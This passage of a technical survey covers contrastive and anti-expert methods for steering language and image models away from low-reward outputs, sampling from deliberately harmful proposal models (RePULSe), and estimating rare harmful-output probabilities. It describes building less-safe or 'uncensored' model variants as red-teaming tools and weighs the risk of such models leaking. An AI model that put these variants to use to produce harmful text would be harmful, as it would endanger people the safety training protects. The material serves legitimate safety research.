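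A reply can score high on harmlessness without saying anything useful, as one example from the preprint shows. Asked how to hurt someone with an ice pick, Llama-2-7b with a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness replied "Hi there." This scored 1.91 for harmlessness and −2.34 for helpfulness. With the harmlessness and helpfulness weights reversed, the model described how to stab someone.

### Reversed preferences in image generation

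The closest match to $\pi^-$ among these systems generates images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a network that predicts the noise in the current image. Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice per step, once with the user's prompt $c$ and once with an empty or negative prompt $c'$. It then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

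$$\hat\epsilon = (1 + \omega)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - \omega\,\epsilon(x_t, c')$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised image and $\omega$ is the guidance strength. The formula has the same form as the token rule that uses an anti-expert but no separate expert, with the second prediction as the anti-expert.

After preference training, the same improved network usually makes both predictions. In *Diffusion-NPO*, Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) argue that the second prediction should come from a model with the opposite preferences. They train that model with existing methods, either replacing a reward $R$ between 0 and 1 with $1 - R$, or swapping the preferred and rejected images in each pair. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of either change is $\pi^-$.

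In practice they found the pure negative model too different from the positive one. Guidance needs the two noise predictions to be correlated. If they were independent, each with a variance of 1, their combination would have a variance of $(1+\omega)^2 + \omega^2$, which is 61 at $\omega = 5$. So they add back part of the change in weights that the positive training produced. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $\eta$ for the change from positive training and $\delta$ for the change from negative training, the negative model has weights

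$$\theta_{\text{neg}} = \theta + a\eta + b\delta, \qquad 0 \leq a, b \leq 1$$

The model that finally steers the images is therefore a softened version of $\pi^-$.

Their most informative test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with about 0.9 billion parameters, after DPO training. They kept that model for the first prediction and varied the second. Three automated scorers that approximate human preferences gave these averages:

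| Source of the second prediction | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same DPO model | 21.12 | 27.19 | 0.27 |
| The original model | 21.26 | 26.96 | 0.13 |
| The negative model | 21.58 | 27.60 | 0.31 |

The negative model did best on all three scores, and contrasting with the original model lowered two of them. This is some evidence that reversed preferences add information the original model lacks. But using a 60/40 mix of the DPO model's and the original model's weights for the second prediction also clearly improved on the DPO model alone. That mixture had never trained on reversed preferences, so part of the benefit probably comes from steering away from a moderately worse model.

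Wang and colleagues also tested whether longer positive training would work as well as adding negative training. Ten times the usual DPO training gave a PickScore of 21.05, lower than the 21.47 from one round of DPO plus one of negative training. On ImageReward, however, seven times the usual DPO training scored 0.40, higher than the combination's 0.31. Adding the negative model improved every DPO model they tested, though sometimes only slightly.

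In the video experiments, the benefit depended on the reward used to train the negative model. On prompts about people, a negative model trained against PickScore raised the average PickScore from 22.55 to 23.35 but lowered the aesthetic score from 6.46 to 6.24. A negative model trained against both HPSv2 and the aesthetic score improved all four measures. In a small study of still images, 15 volunteers compared 750 pairs and favoured the images made with the negative model, most clearly for fine detail.

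*Self-NPO* (2025) trains the negative model without preference labels. It uses the generator's own images, sometimes produced with deliberately degraded sampling. The reasoning is that people dislike blurry or malformed images, so a weaker generator is roughly one with reversed preferences. To save computation, the method trains on partly denoised images instead of running every generation to the end.

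This negative model, which needs no preference labels, worked about as well as the labelled one on some measures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised ImageReward from 0.11 to 0.28 and PickScore from 20.75 to 21.00. The model trained on reversed preferences reached 0.20 and 21.26. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the two methods were within about 0.01 on both measures.

These results make it harder to attribute Diffusion-NPO's gains to reward information. A model weakened by its own output has learned nothing about preferences except that flaws are bad. That may be nearly enough for images, where common faults are technical, such as blur. But the approach is unlikely to transfer to harmful text, which can be fluent. A weakened language model would mostly write worse, so steering away from it would do little to prevent well-written insults.

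### Reward-weighted guidance for token sequences

Language models can use classifier-free guidance too, by contrasting next-token probabilities under two conditions. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, 2026) extends this to many conditions and arbitrary rewards. The model takes a list of properties $a$ as an extra input and generates a sequence that has them. The user supplies a reward $r(a)$ for each combination of properties, and can change it without retraining the model.

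The derivation starts from the expected reward after choosing a token. By Bayes' rule,

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid y_{1:t}] = \sum_a r(a)\,P(a \mid y_{1:t-1})\,\frac{\pi(y_t \mid a, y_{1:t-1})}{\pi(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})}$$

Each ratio compares the model with and without one set of properties, as guidance does. There are too many combinations to add up, so the practical method draws $n$ of them from the data and standardises their rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Writing $A_i$ for these standardised rewards, it adds the following to the log-probability of each token:

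$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\,\big[\log\pi(y_t \mid a_i, y_{1:t-1}) - \log\pi(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})\big]$$

Combinations with below-average rewards have negative weights, so they act as anti-experts. Because the weights add up to zero, the second logarithm cancels and only the contrast between better and worse conditions remains. With $n = 2$, the weights are +1 and −1, and the method reduces to the DExperts rule with $\alpha = \gamma/2$.

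The practical method makes two approximations that the derivation does not. It draws properties from the data as a whole, regardless of which are likely given the sequence so far. It also replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which, as Peysakhovich and Berman note, undervalues tokens whose outcomes vary widely. They justify this replacement with Jensen's inequality, but that argument requires non-negative weights, so it does not apply to the standardised version they run.

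They tested the method on strings that encode molecules, so the results don't cover prose or safety. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on about 10 billion tokens of these strings, labelled with 25 chemical properties, and then tried 24 reward functions. They compared the method with reinforcement learning with settings tuned for each function, picking the best of four samples, and asking the model directly for the best combination of properties. To keep the outputs plausible, they restricted each token choice to the unguided model's 0.95 nucleus.

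Guidance produced gains similar to those of a fairly long run of reinforcement learning and kept the molecules diverse. Asking directly for the best properties did better on average, but worse on four reward functions whose ideal combination of properties was rare in the training data. The molecule model satisfied over 95% of the properties requested. Text developers would face an extra difficulty, because they would need a model that can reliably produce a response with a requested harmlessness score.

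### How much quality the contrast costs

The most discouraging result for safety comes from a pilot study by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*. They contrasted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, with an "uncensored" version of it that also had a prompt telling it to behave unsafely. On BeaverTails, a set of questions for testing safety, they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The share of harmful responses dropped from 12.28% to 6.55%. Over the same range, the quality score of responses that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to nearly zero. (The score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the response to one of its own.)

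This looks like a verdict on contrasting safe and harmful models, but the formula probably explains much of the collapse. Their printed rule is

$$z_t^{\text{safe}} - \alpha\,z_t^{\text{unsafe}}$$

without the extra $\alpha z_t^{\text{safe}}$ that the DExperts rule would add. Suppose the two models agree on a token, as they should for most of a harmless answer. The rule then multiplies its logit by $1 - \alpha$, which has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the temperature doubles, and at $\alpha = 1$ all the tokens on which the models agree become equally likely. With the missing term restored, tokens on which the models agree would keep their original probabilities at any $\alpha$.

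The printed rule also has no plausibility cut-off. The pilot study may still have limited the candidate tokens, since pure gibberish is unlikely to be harmful 6.55% of the time. Either way, the study shows that this version of the contrast fails at high strength. The anti-expert experiments on GPT-2 kept the term this rule omits and used a cut-off, and the generated text lost some fluency but did not collapse.

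Hu and colleagues conclude that a system should intervene only where it needs to. In their main method, a separate guard model checks the text as it is generated, while the system hides the newest 40 tokens from the user. If the guard flags the text, the system deletes the hidden tokens and regenerates them with an intervention, up to five times.

| Method | Harmful responses | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
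| Contrast on every token, α = 1 | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| Contrast only after a warning, α = 1 | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| Written self-criticism after a warning | 4.53% | 55.95 |

Limiting the contrast to flagged passages restored most of the quality and reduced harm further. The retries probably account for some of the reduction, because regenerating a passage until the guard model approves it should help even without contrast. The method in the last row also reduced harm without a negative model. The model writes a short criticism of its own answer and continues from it, which did as well on harm and better on quality.

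The trade-off between safety and helpfulness can be milder than this. MCA raised both scores in most of its single-objective tests, though it used separate settings for each. When it balanced the two objectives in one response, giving more weight to harmlessness generally made answers shorter and more evasive.

### Paying for extra passes

Every additional model or prompt requires another forward pass, the computation that produces the next-token probabilities. Unlike training, which is done once, this computation is repeated for every token the system generates.

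| Method | Output | Passes per step |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts with large helpers | Text | 3 full passes instead of 1 |
| DExperts with small helpers | Text | About 1.3 times the work of 1 pass |
| MCA with two objectives | Text | 4, or 3 with a shared adversarial prompt |
| Diffusion-NPO and Self-NPO | Images and video | 2, the same as ordinary guidance |
| Reward-weighted guidance with 8 conditions | Molecules | 9 instead of 1 |

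For text, small helpers give the best balance between results and computation. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters and GPT-2 Large about 774 million, so adding two small helpers to GPT-2 Large increases computation by roughly a third. With small helpers, 11.8% of prompts had a toxic continuation, compared with 12.8% with large ones, though perplexity rose from 32.4 to 38.2. The relative increase in computation could be smaller for a much larger base model. The helpers must share the base model's vocabulary so that the system can add their logits token by token.

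Prompt-based methods need only one set of weights, and a server can process the different prompts in parallel. Parallel processing reduces the delay more than the total computation, and each prompt still needs its own working memory. In image generation, the contrast adds almost no computation because guidance already makes two predictions per step. Diffusion-NPO adds only the storage for a second set of weight changes.

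Applying the contrast selectively also saves computation. When Hu and colleagues' system used contrast with 40 hidden tokens, users waited for an average of 57.7 tokens per response. Each intervention adds another 40 tokens to the wait, so the system intervened about 0.44 times per response on average. The negative model runs only during these interventions, but the guard model checks the text every 20 tokens.

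Developers can also train a single model to imitate the combined policies. Peysakhovich and Berman trained their unguided model to imitate the guided one for 50 steps, using eight conditions, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning, which improved significantly faster from this starting point. This removes the extra computation per token, but users lose the ability to change the strength or the reward at any time, which is the main convenience of combining policies during generation.

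## Drawing samples from the low-reward policy

Training a model away from $\pi^-$ needs samples from $\pi^-$. Generating them exactly would require the look-ahead function, which nobody can compute for a real model. The usual workaround is to draw responses from another distribution, called the proposal, and weight them to approximate $\pi^-$. How well this works depends mostly on the proposal.

### Weighting responses from a proposal

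Zhao and colleagues use self-normalised importance sampling. For one prompt $x$ and a proposal $q$, the steps are:

1. Draw $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from $q$.
2. Score each response with the reward model and compute its raw weight,
$$\tilde w_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\exp(-\beta_- r(x,y_i))}{q(y_i \mid x)}$$
3. Divide each raw weight by the sum of all $K$, which gives weights $w_i$ that add up to one.
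4. To estimate the average of some quantity $f$ under $\pi^-$, add up $w_i f(y_i)$. To get a single approximate sample, pick one of the $K$ responses with probability $w_i$.

A response gets a large weight if $\pi^-$ favours it and the proposal rarely produces it. In the four-response example, tilting the base model with $\beta = 1$, the raw weights under two proposals are:

| Response | π₀ exp(−r) | Weight if q is the base model | Weight if q is uniform |
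|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.0812 | 0.135 | 0.325 |
| Vague | 0.3000 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Rude | 0.7315 | 7.39 | 2.93 |
| Abusive | 0.4034 | 403 | 1.61 |

Suppose ten draws from the base model give six helpful responses, three vague ones and one rude one. The raw weights add up to $6 \times 0.135 + 3 \times 1 + 7.39 = 11.2$, so the rude response gets 66% of the weight, the vague ones 27% and the helpful ones 7%. The correct shares are 48%, 20% and 5%, with the remaining 27% on the abusive response, which is absent from this batch and from about 99% of all batches of ten. If an abusive response replaces one of the vague ones, it gets 97.5% of the weight instead of the correct 27%.

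With the uniform proposal, a batch of eight that contains each response twice reproduces $\pi^-$ exactly after weighting. Although the uniform proposal is not especially close to $\pi^-$, it produces every important response often enough for the weights to correct the difference.

The usual diagnostic for uneven weights is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i \tilde w_i)^2 / \sum_i \tilde w_i^2$, which is $K$ when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when one response dominates. It is 2.2 for the batch without the abusive response and 1.05 for the batch with it. The diagnostic looks better when the sampler has missed the failure because it is computed only from the responses in the batch.

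### Why the model in training is a poor proposal

Using the model in training as the proposal requires no extra sampling, since ordinary reinforcement learning already samples from it. The importance weights then simplify to $\exp(-\beta_- r)$. But training makes the model less likely to produce low-reward responses, which have the largest weights.

Suppose training in the example has reached $\pi^+$ with $\beta_+ = 1$, and the target tilts that model toward low-reward responses with $\beta_- = 2$. The target gives 75% of its probability to the rude and abusive responses, but the model produces them only 0.28% of the time. Zhao and colleagues draw four or five responses per prompt in their larger experiments. With five, 98.6% of batches contain no rude or abusive response, and 71% contain only helpful ones. In those all-helpful batches, each response gets a weight of 0.2 because the weights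 must add up to one, so the suppression term would make good text less likely.

Weighting can't fix this, because the sampler can only return responses that are in the batch. The chance of returning a particular response $y$ is at most the chance that $y$ is in the batch, which is at most $K q(y \mid x)$. In the example, the abusive response has a target probability of 27%, but the sampler returns it with a probability of at most about 1 in 380,000. At $K = 1$, the only weight is always 1, so the approximate sample is a draw from the proposal.

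### A second model that learns to find bad outputs

RePULSe trains a second language model, $q_\xi$, to serve as the proposal. It can start as a copy of the main model, and in the experiments it gets one update for every update of the main model. Each batch from $q_\xi$ is used to train the proposal, and its weighted responses also stand in for samples from $\pi^-_\theta$ when the main model learns what to avoid. The proposal doesn't have to match its target exactly, because the weights correct moderate errors.

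Any method that fits one distribution to another could train the proposal. Reinforcement learning on the negated reward, with the KL penalty in place, would minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^-)$. Zhao and colleagues minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^- \,\|\, q)$ instead. The two divergences rank imperfect proposals differently. In this invented example, the target divides nearly all its probability between two kinds of bad output:

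| Distribution | Insults | Threats | Harmless text | KL(q‖π⁻) | KL(π⁻‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target π⁻ | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow proposal | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 2.73 |
| Broad proposal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The first divergence, the direction researchers call mode-seeking, averages over the proposal's samples. It penalises the broad proposal for its harmless text but barely penalises the narrow one for omitting threats, because the narrow one almost never samples them. The second, the mass-covering direction, averages over the target's samples. Half of these are threats, so a proposal that omits them receives a large penalty.

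Drawing harmless text is a less serious mistake for a sampler than missing a kind of harmful text. Half of the broad proposal's responses are harmless, but each has a weight of only 0.02, compared with 1.98 for an insult or a threat. A batch of five contains a threat 76% of the time with the broad proposal but only 0.5% of the time with the narrow one, so with the narrow proposal the main model would hardly ever learn to avoid threats. Zhao and colleagues say they use the mass-covering direction because of this need for variety. They add that a reward-seeking policy, by contrast, may only need to find one or a few good kinds of response.

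### The proposal's training loss

The loss comes from contrastive twist learning, one of the methods in the 2024 paper on twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Sequential Monte Carlo builds several partial responses in parallel, periodically copying the promising ones and dropping the others. A twist function $\psi_t$ determines which ones are promising by approximating the look-ahead function. For every $t$, contrastive twist learning fits $\psi_t$ so that $\pi_\theta(y_{1:t} \mid x)\,\psi_t(y_{1:t})$, once normalised, matches the target's distribution over the first $t$ tokens, using the mass-covering direction of the KL divergence.

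The 2024 paper learned the twists directly, either with a small addition to the existing network, which has limited capacity, or with a separate language model. The second option requires running two models for every token generated. RePULSe learns the proposal and derives the twists from it:

$$\log\psi_t(y_{1:t}) = \log q_\xi(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

Only $q_\xi$ needs to run during generation. The main model then evaluates the finished response in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it. RePULSe also does not copy or drop partial responses.

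With this choice, the proposal's parameters $\xi$ move in the direction

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^-_\theta}\big[\nabla_\xi\log q_\xi(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_t}\big[\nabla_\xi\log q_\xi(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\big]\Big)$$

where $\mu_t$ draws the first $t-1$ tokens from the main model and token $t$ from the proposal. The first term makes low-reward responses more probable under the proposal. The second averages to zero, because the probabilities of the next token always add up to one. Without it, the update would be distributional policy gradient, the method of the 2019 paper *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. In practice, the algorithm estimates both terms from weighted samples of $q_\xi$.

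The second term is zero on average, but Zhao and colleagues found that removing it worsened results in their larger experiments, though it made little difference in the two-token test. They traced this to prompts for which every sample from the proposal was the same response. The first term alone then raises the probability of that response, which makes another identical batch more likely, and the proposal collapses onto it. With both terms, the two estimates cancel and the proposal stays the same.

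They also suggest that near the optimum the two terms cancel sample by sample, which would make the updates less noisy. The cancellation is exact only for the first token, because $\mu_t$ draws the earlier tokens from the main model instead of the target. In the earlier example of two-token responses, a perfect proposal gives the abusive response a probability of $0.301 \times 0.574 = 0.173$ under $\mu_2$, compared with 0.266 under the target. The updates therefore remain somewhat noisy even though the proposal is correct.

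### Bad outputs that the proposal never finds

The mass-covering loss is an average over samples from $\pi^-$, which aren't available, so training estimates it from the proposal's own weighted samples. A kind of failure that the proposal never produces therefore has no effect on the estimate. With the narrow proposal above, 95% of batches of five contain only insults. If each kind of output is a single response, the two terms cancel in those batches and the proposal doesn't change. Only one batch in 200 contains a threat and so provides any information about threats, and in that batch the threat gets more than 99% of the weight.

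In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from this problem. To estimate the probability that a model produces a rare event, they retrain a copy of it, the proposal, to produce that event more often. They argue that measures penalising missing coverage depend most on responses that the proposal rarely samples, so estimates from finite batches look best when coverage is worst. They therefore use a mode-seeking penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which can be estimated reliably from the proposal's samples. In their comparison, this penalty produced much more even weights than a coverage-based one. They acknowledge that it can't recover kinds of failure that the search has missed entirely.

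Zhao and colleagues use the divergence to pull the proposal towards low reward, while Yang and colleagues have a separate signal for that and use the divergence penalty only to keep the proposal from drifting too far. Neither choice guarantees coverage. Zhao and colleagues say the proposal has to keep exploring as its target moves, and expect this to be harder with larger models and with models that start out well trained, since these provide few bad samples to learn from. Their own experiments used small models with fairly strong KL penalties, which help preserve variety.

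### Estimating how often a model fails

Several 2026 papers use the same ideas to measure the probability of a bad output. Let $A$ be the set of bad responses and $\pi$ the model under test. The estimate is the average of

$$\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,\mathbb{1}[y_i \in A]$$

over $K$ responses from the proposal. Both probabilities are already normalised, so the estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every bad response that the model can. The ideal proposal is the model conditioned on a bad response, which is the threshold version of the contrastive policy.

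Yang and colleagues divide the error of this estimate into two parts. Let $p$ be the true probability of a bad output and $\rho$ its probability under the proposal. Then

$$\frac{K\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho} + \frac{\chi^2}{\rho}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{y \in A}\frac{\pi(y \mid A)^2}{q(y \mid A)} - 1$$

The first part shrinks as bad outputs become more common in the samples. The second grows when the proposal changes the proportions among them. In the four-response example, let the event be a rude or abusive response, which has probability 0.1 under the base model:

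| Proposal | Rude | Abusive | Samples showing the event | K × relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (direct sampling) | 0.099 | 0.001 | 10% | 9 |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 2.9 |
| Mostly abusive | 0.01 | 0.98 | 99% | 97 |

The last proposal almost always produces the event, but it needs nearly 11 times as many samples as direct sampling for the same accuracy because it underproduces rude responses, which account for 99% of the event's true probability. A proposal that favors the worst responses can therefore be a poor way to estimate the event's probability.

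Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each StrongREJECT request. They sample answers from a less safe version of the model under test, which they create by altering the model's internal activity as it runs. To keep the importance weights even, they can mix this version's next-token probabilities with the original model's, or switch to the original model partway through the answer. After the switch, both models give each token the same probability, so only the part before the switch affects the weight. They choose the settings using 10% of the requests.

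With 1,000 samples per request, most of their estimates agree closely with direct estimates from 10,000. Across their tests, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, with 500 enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$. The method worked about as well for estimating rates of flattery and fabricated claims. However, an event of probability $10^{-4}$ occurs on average only once in 10,000 direct samples, so those samples can't be used to check the paper's much smaller estimates.

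**Iterative unalignment.** Yang and colleagues wanted reference values for much rarer events, so they chose events whose probabilities are easy to calculate. Most of their 319 events consist of a particular token appearing somewhere in a short continuation. The model's next-token probabilities along ordinary samples give a precise estimate of such an event's probability, even if the token never appears in those samples. They used GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters).

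For events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token continuations from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. Direct sampling needed about 92 million, or about 84,000 times as many. Including the computation used to train the proposal reduces this advantage to a factor of about 950. With only 128 samples, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 15 for events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$. With slightly more computation, the tilted sampling of Dorman and colleagues found no events rarer than about $10^{-5}$.

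The savings were smaller for more complicated events. When three tokens all had to appear in any order, the largest saving was a factor of 196, or 11 with training included. For common events, training takes more computation than it saves. When three tokens had to appear in a set order, an event with probability 1 in 390, the method used about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling.

The search in these tests also had an unusually good guide, the probability of the target token at each step. For more complex failures, Yang and colleagues suggest that the search could be guided by a necessary step towards the failure, such as an agent issuing a delete command. In preliminary tests, less exact guides also worked but gave larger errors. Nobody has yet shown that the largest savings carry over to harmful behaviour.

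**Weighted ensemble sampling.** In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses in parallel from the original model, without a proposal model. They pause at checkpoints to group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end badly. They then copy some responses and drop others so that each group has about the same number, and adjust the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

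For example, suppose 98 of 100 unfinished responses look ordinary and two look likely to turn out bad. After regrouping, there are 50 of each, and each ordinary response has a weight of 0.0196 while each of the others has a weight of 0.0004. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that turn out bad. A poor grouping makes this estimate noisier, but it is still correct on average. Liu and colleagues first group responses by the model's internal representations, because the first few words give a scorer little information. Later they switch to the scorer.

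One test estimated the probability that TinyStories-33M would produce toxic text when continuing a children's story. Direct sampling gave a reference probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. Averaged over 40 runs of 14,336 samples, the best versions of the method came within 1% to 4% of this reference. That close agreement is partly luck, since the reference is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million and has a standard error of about 28%. Estimates from single runs varied by more than the probability itself.

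On the paper's variance-based measure, which is more informative, the best result was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient, even though 97% of its final responses were toxic. The same formula gives about 0.47 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 0.63 for the method of Angell and colleagues, the two proposal-based methods in the comparison, and about 45% of their samples were toxic. As in the four-response example, sampling the event frequently did not ensure an accurate estimate.

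Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run:

| Type of request | Reference probability | Error, weighted ensemble | Error, Angell and colleagues' method | Error, twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 14% | 31% | 54% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.8% | 16% | 44% | 79% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 26% | 129% | 100% |

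Only the last of these events is rare. For the other two, drawing 1,024 samples directly would give standard errors of 19% and 16%, about the same as the spread between weighted ensemble runs. The comparison may also understate how well the rival methods can perform. Harmful answers to the disinformation request made up 2.34% of the samples from the proposal built with Angell and colleagues' method, slightly less than the original model's 2.6%, so the proposal evidently did not make such answers more likely, as it was meant to.

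The weighted ensemble has its clearest advantage when the definition of a bad output changes after sampling. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and reused the old samples. The proposal-based estimates were off by about 60%, because their proposals had concentrated on the original event. The ensemble versions that used internal representations stayed within about 2% of the reference. This would help anyone who expects to revise a reward model or a harm policy.

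| Method | Extra model | Saving in samples over direct sampling | Rarest events with a direct or calculated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Altered version of the model | 10 to 20 times | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Yang and colleagues | Retrained copy | About 84,000 times at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ (950 times in computation with training) | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Liu and colleagues | None | About 2 times | About 10⁻⁵ |

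The savings are not directly comparable, since rarer events leave more room for improvement and the three papers measured different events.

### The hazard of a harmful proposal

A good proposal for $\pi^-$ is a language model that readily produces the outputs its developers want to prevent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a capable proposal could cause significant harm if someone released, leaked or stole it. They respond that their own models are too small to do much damage, that the proposal generally produces fewer bad outputs as the main model improves, and that the method creates no new capability, since anyone can get a similar model through reinforcement learning on the negated reward.

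The point about scale applies to the published experiments but not to the models for deployment that the method is meant to train. The second reply conflicts with the method's purpose. RePULSe depends on the proposal continuing to find bad outputs after the main model has stopped producing them, so a proposal that is safer because it no longer finds them is no longer useful for training. Checkpoints from earlier in training would also remain harmful unless the developers deleted them.

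The last reply is right about the technique. A malicious developer would learn little from RePULSe that the flipped-sign accident at OpenAI had not already shown in 2019. But the hazard comes mainly from the trained model. A laboratory that would otherwise never have built a harmful version of its best system would now have one on its servers, and a thief could use it without having the data or computing power to train one. How much this adds to the risk depends on which models are already available. People already circulate "uncensored" versions of small open models, so another one changes little. But if the model is more capable than any open one, the proposal might be the only version without safety training.

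One advantage of the training use is that developers can delete a proposal when training ends, whereas an anti-expert that steers generation has to stay in service as long as the product does. During training, developers could also protect the proposal's weights as strictly as the main model's and keep its samples out of shared logs.

Weighted ensemble sampling avoids the problem by never building a harmful model, though it still produces harmful text. In principle, it could also supply training samples, because multiplying each finished response's weight by $\exp(-\beta_- r)$ and normalising would approximate $\pi^-_\theta$. But its published tests used about 1,000 to 14,000 samples per prompt, while RePULSe uses four or five.

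## Combining the policies during training

Training can also use samples from the low-reward policy to update the model's own weights, so that the finished system runs without a second model. RePULSe (Zhao et al., NeurIPS 2025) adds a suppression term to ordinary reinforcement learning. REINFORCE raises the average reward, while the suppression term lowers the model's probability on samples from $\pi^-_\theta$.

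### The training loop

Each step of RePULSe works on a batch of prompts:

1. The proposal $q_\xi$ generates several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. An update on these responses moves the proposal towards $\pi^-_\theta$.
3. The same responses, with their importance weights, stand in for samples from $\pi^-_\theta$.
4. The main model generates its own responses for the REINFORCE term.
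5. One update changes the main model using both sets of responses. This also moves the target $\pi^-_\theta$ for the next batch.

The main model's parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r'(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^-_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $r'$ is the reward minus the KL penalty; Zhao and colleagues call this difference the return. The second term is the gradient for training a model to imitate text, with its sign reversed. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this term, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary REINFORCE.

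Drawing two sets of samples roughly doubles the computation per step. To keep comparisons fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. In the experiment where each REINFORCE run drew 400,000 responses, RePULSe drew 200,000 from the main model and 200,000 from the proposal. RePULSe also has to train a second language model and keep it in memory.

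Zhao and colleagues first tried REINFORCE for the suppression term too, with the average reward of the bad samples as the baseline. This worked poorly because it makes a bad response more likely whenever its reward is above that average. In the four-response example, the average reward under $\pi^-$ is −2.45, so the rude response, with a reward of −2, would become more likely. Raising the baseline fixes this, but they show algebraically that it amounts to adding the reversed imitation gradient, so they use that gradient alone.

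They also considered unlikelihood training, which penalises each token by $-\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is its probability. Its gradient is the reversed imitation gradient times $p/(1-p)$, so it barely affects tokens that are already rare. They did not test it, but expected it to learn quickly at first and do worse on rare failures.

### What the suppression term optimises

The suppression term is the gradient of a familiar quantity. Let $Z^-_\theta(x)$ be the normalising constant of $\pi^-_\theta$, the average of $\exp(-\beta_- r)$ over the current model's responses. Then

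$$\nabla_\theta\log Z^-_\theta = \frac{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\exp(-\beta_- r(x,y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{Z^-_\theta} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^-_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

With exact samples, and leaving the KL penalty aside, RePULSe therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] - \alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\exp(-\beta_- r)\big]$$

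The second part is, up to scale, what risk theorists call the entropic risk measure. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) defines it as $\rho = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(-\beta r)]$, the certain reward that someone with exponential utility would value as much as the random reward $r$. It approaches the average reward as $\beta$ approaches zero. If a model earns a reward of 2 with probability 0.999 and −6 otherwise, its average reward is 1.99, but its entropic value at $\beta = 1$ is only 0.62.

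In these terms, RePULSe maximises $\mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha\beta_-\rho$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta_- = 10$, the average and the risk-adjusted value count equally.

The entropic value is also a worst case over alternative distributions; *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) makes the same point for losses. It is the minimum of $L$, the objective that the contrastive policy minimises, with the current model in place of the base model. Training is therefore a game in which an opponent, approximated by the proposal, looks for low-reward text that is still fairly likely under the model, and the model is trained to make such text harder to find.

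With the threshold target, $Z^-_\theta$ is the probability of a score below $\eta$, so the suppression term lowers $\alpha\log\Pr[r < \eta]$. The logarithm keeps direct correction from fading as bad outputs become rare. At $\alpha = 0.1$, halving the probability of a bad output improves the objective by 0.07, whether the probability drops from 10% to 5% or from two in a million to one in a million.

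In the two-response model used earlier to show fading correction, when the bad response has probability $p = 10^{-6}$, an average REINFORCE step lowers its log-odds by $0.000002\eta$, where $\eta$ is now the step size. With exact samples from the threshold target, the suppression term lowers the log-odds by a further $2\eta\alpha(1-p)$, which at $\alpha = 0.1$ is $0.2\eta$, or 100,000 times the reduction from REINFORCE.

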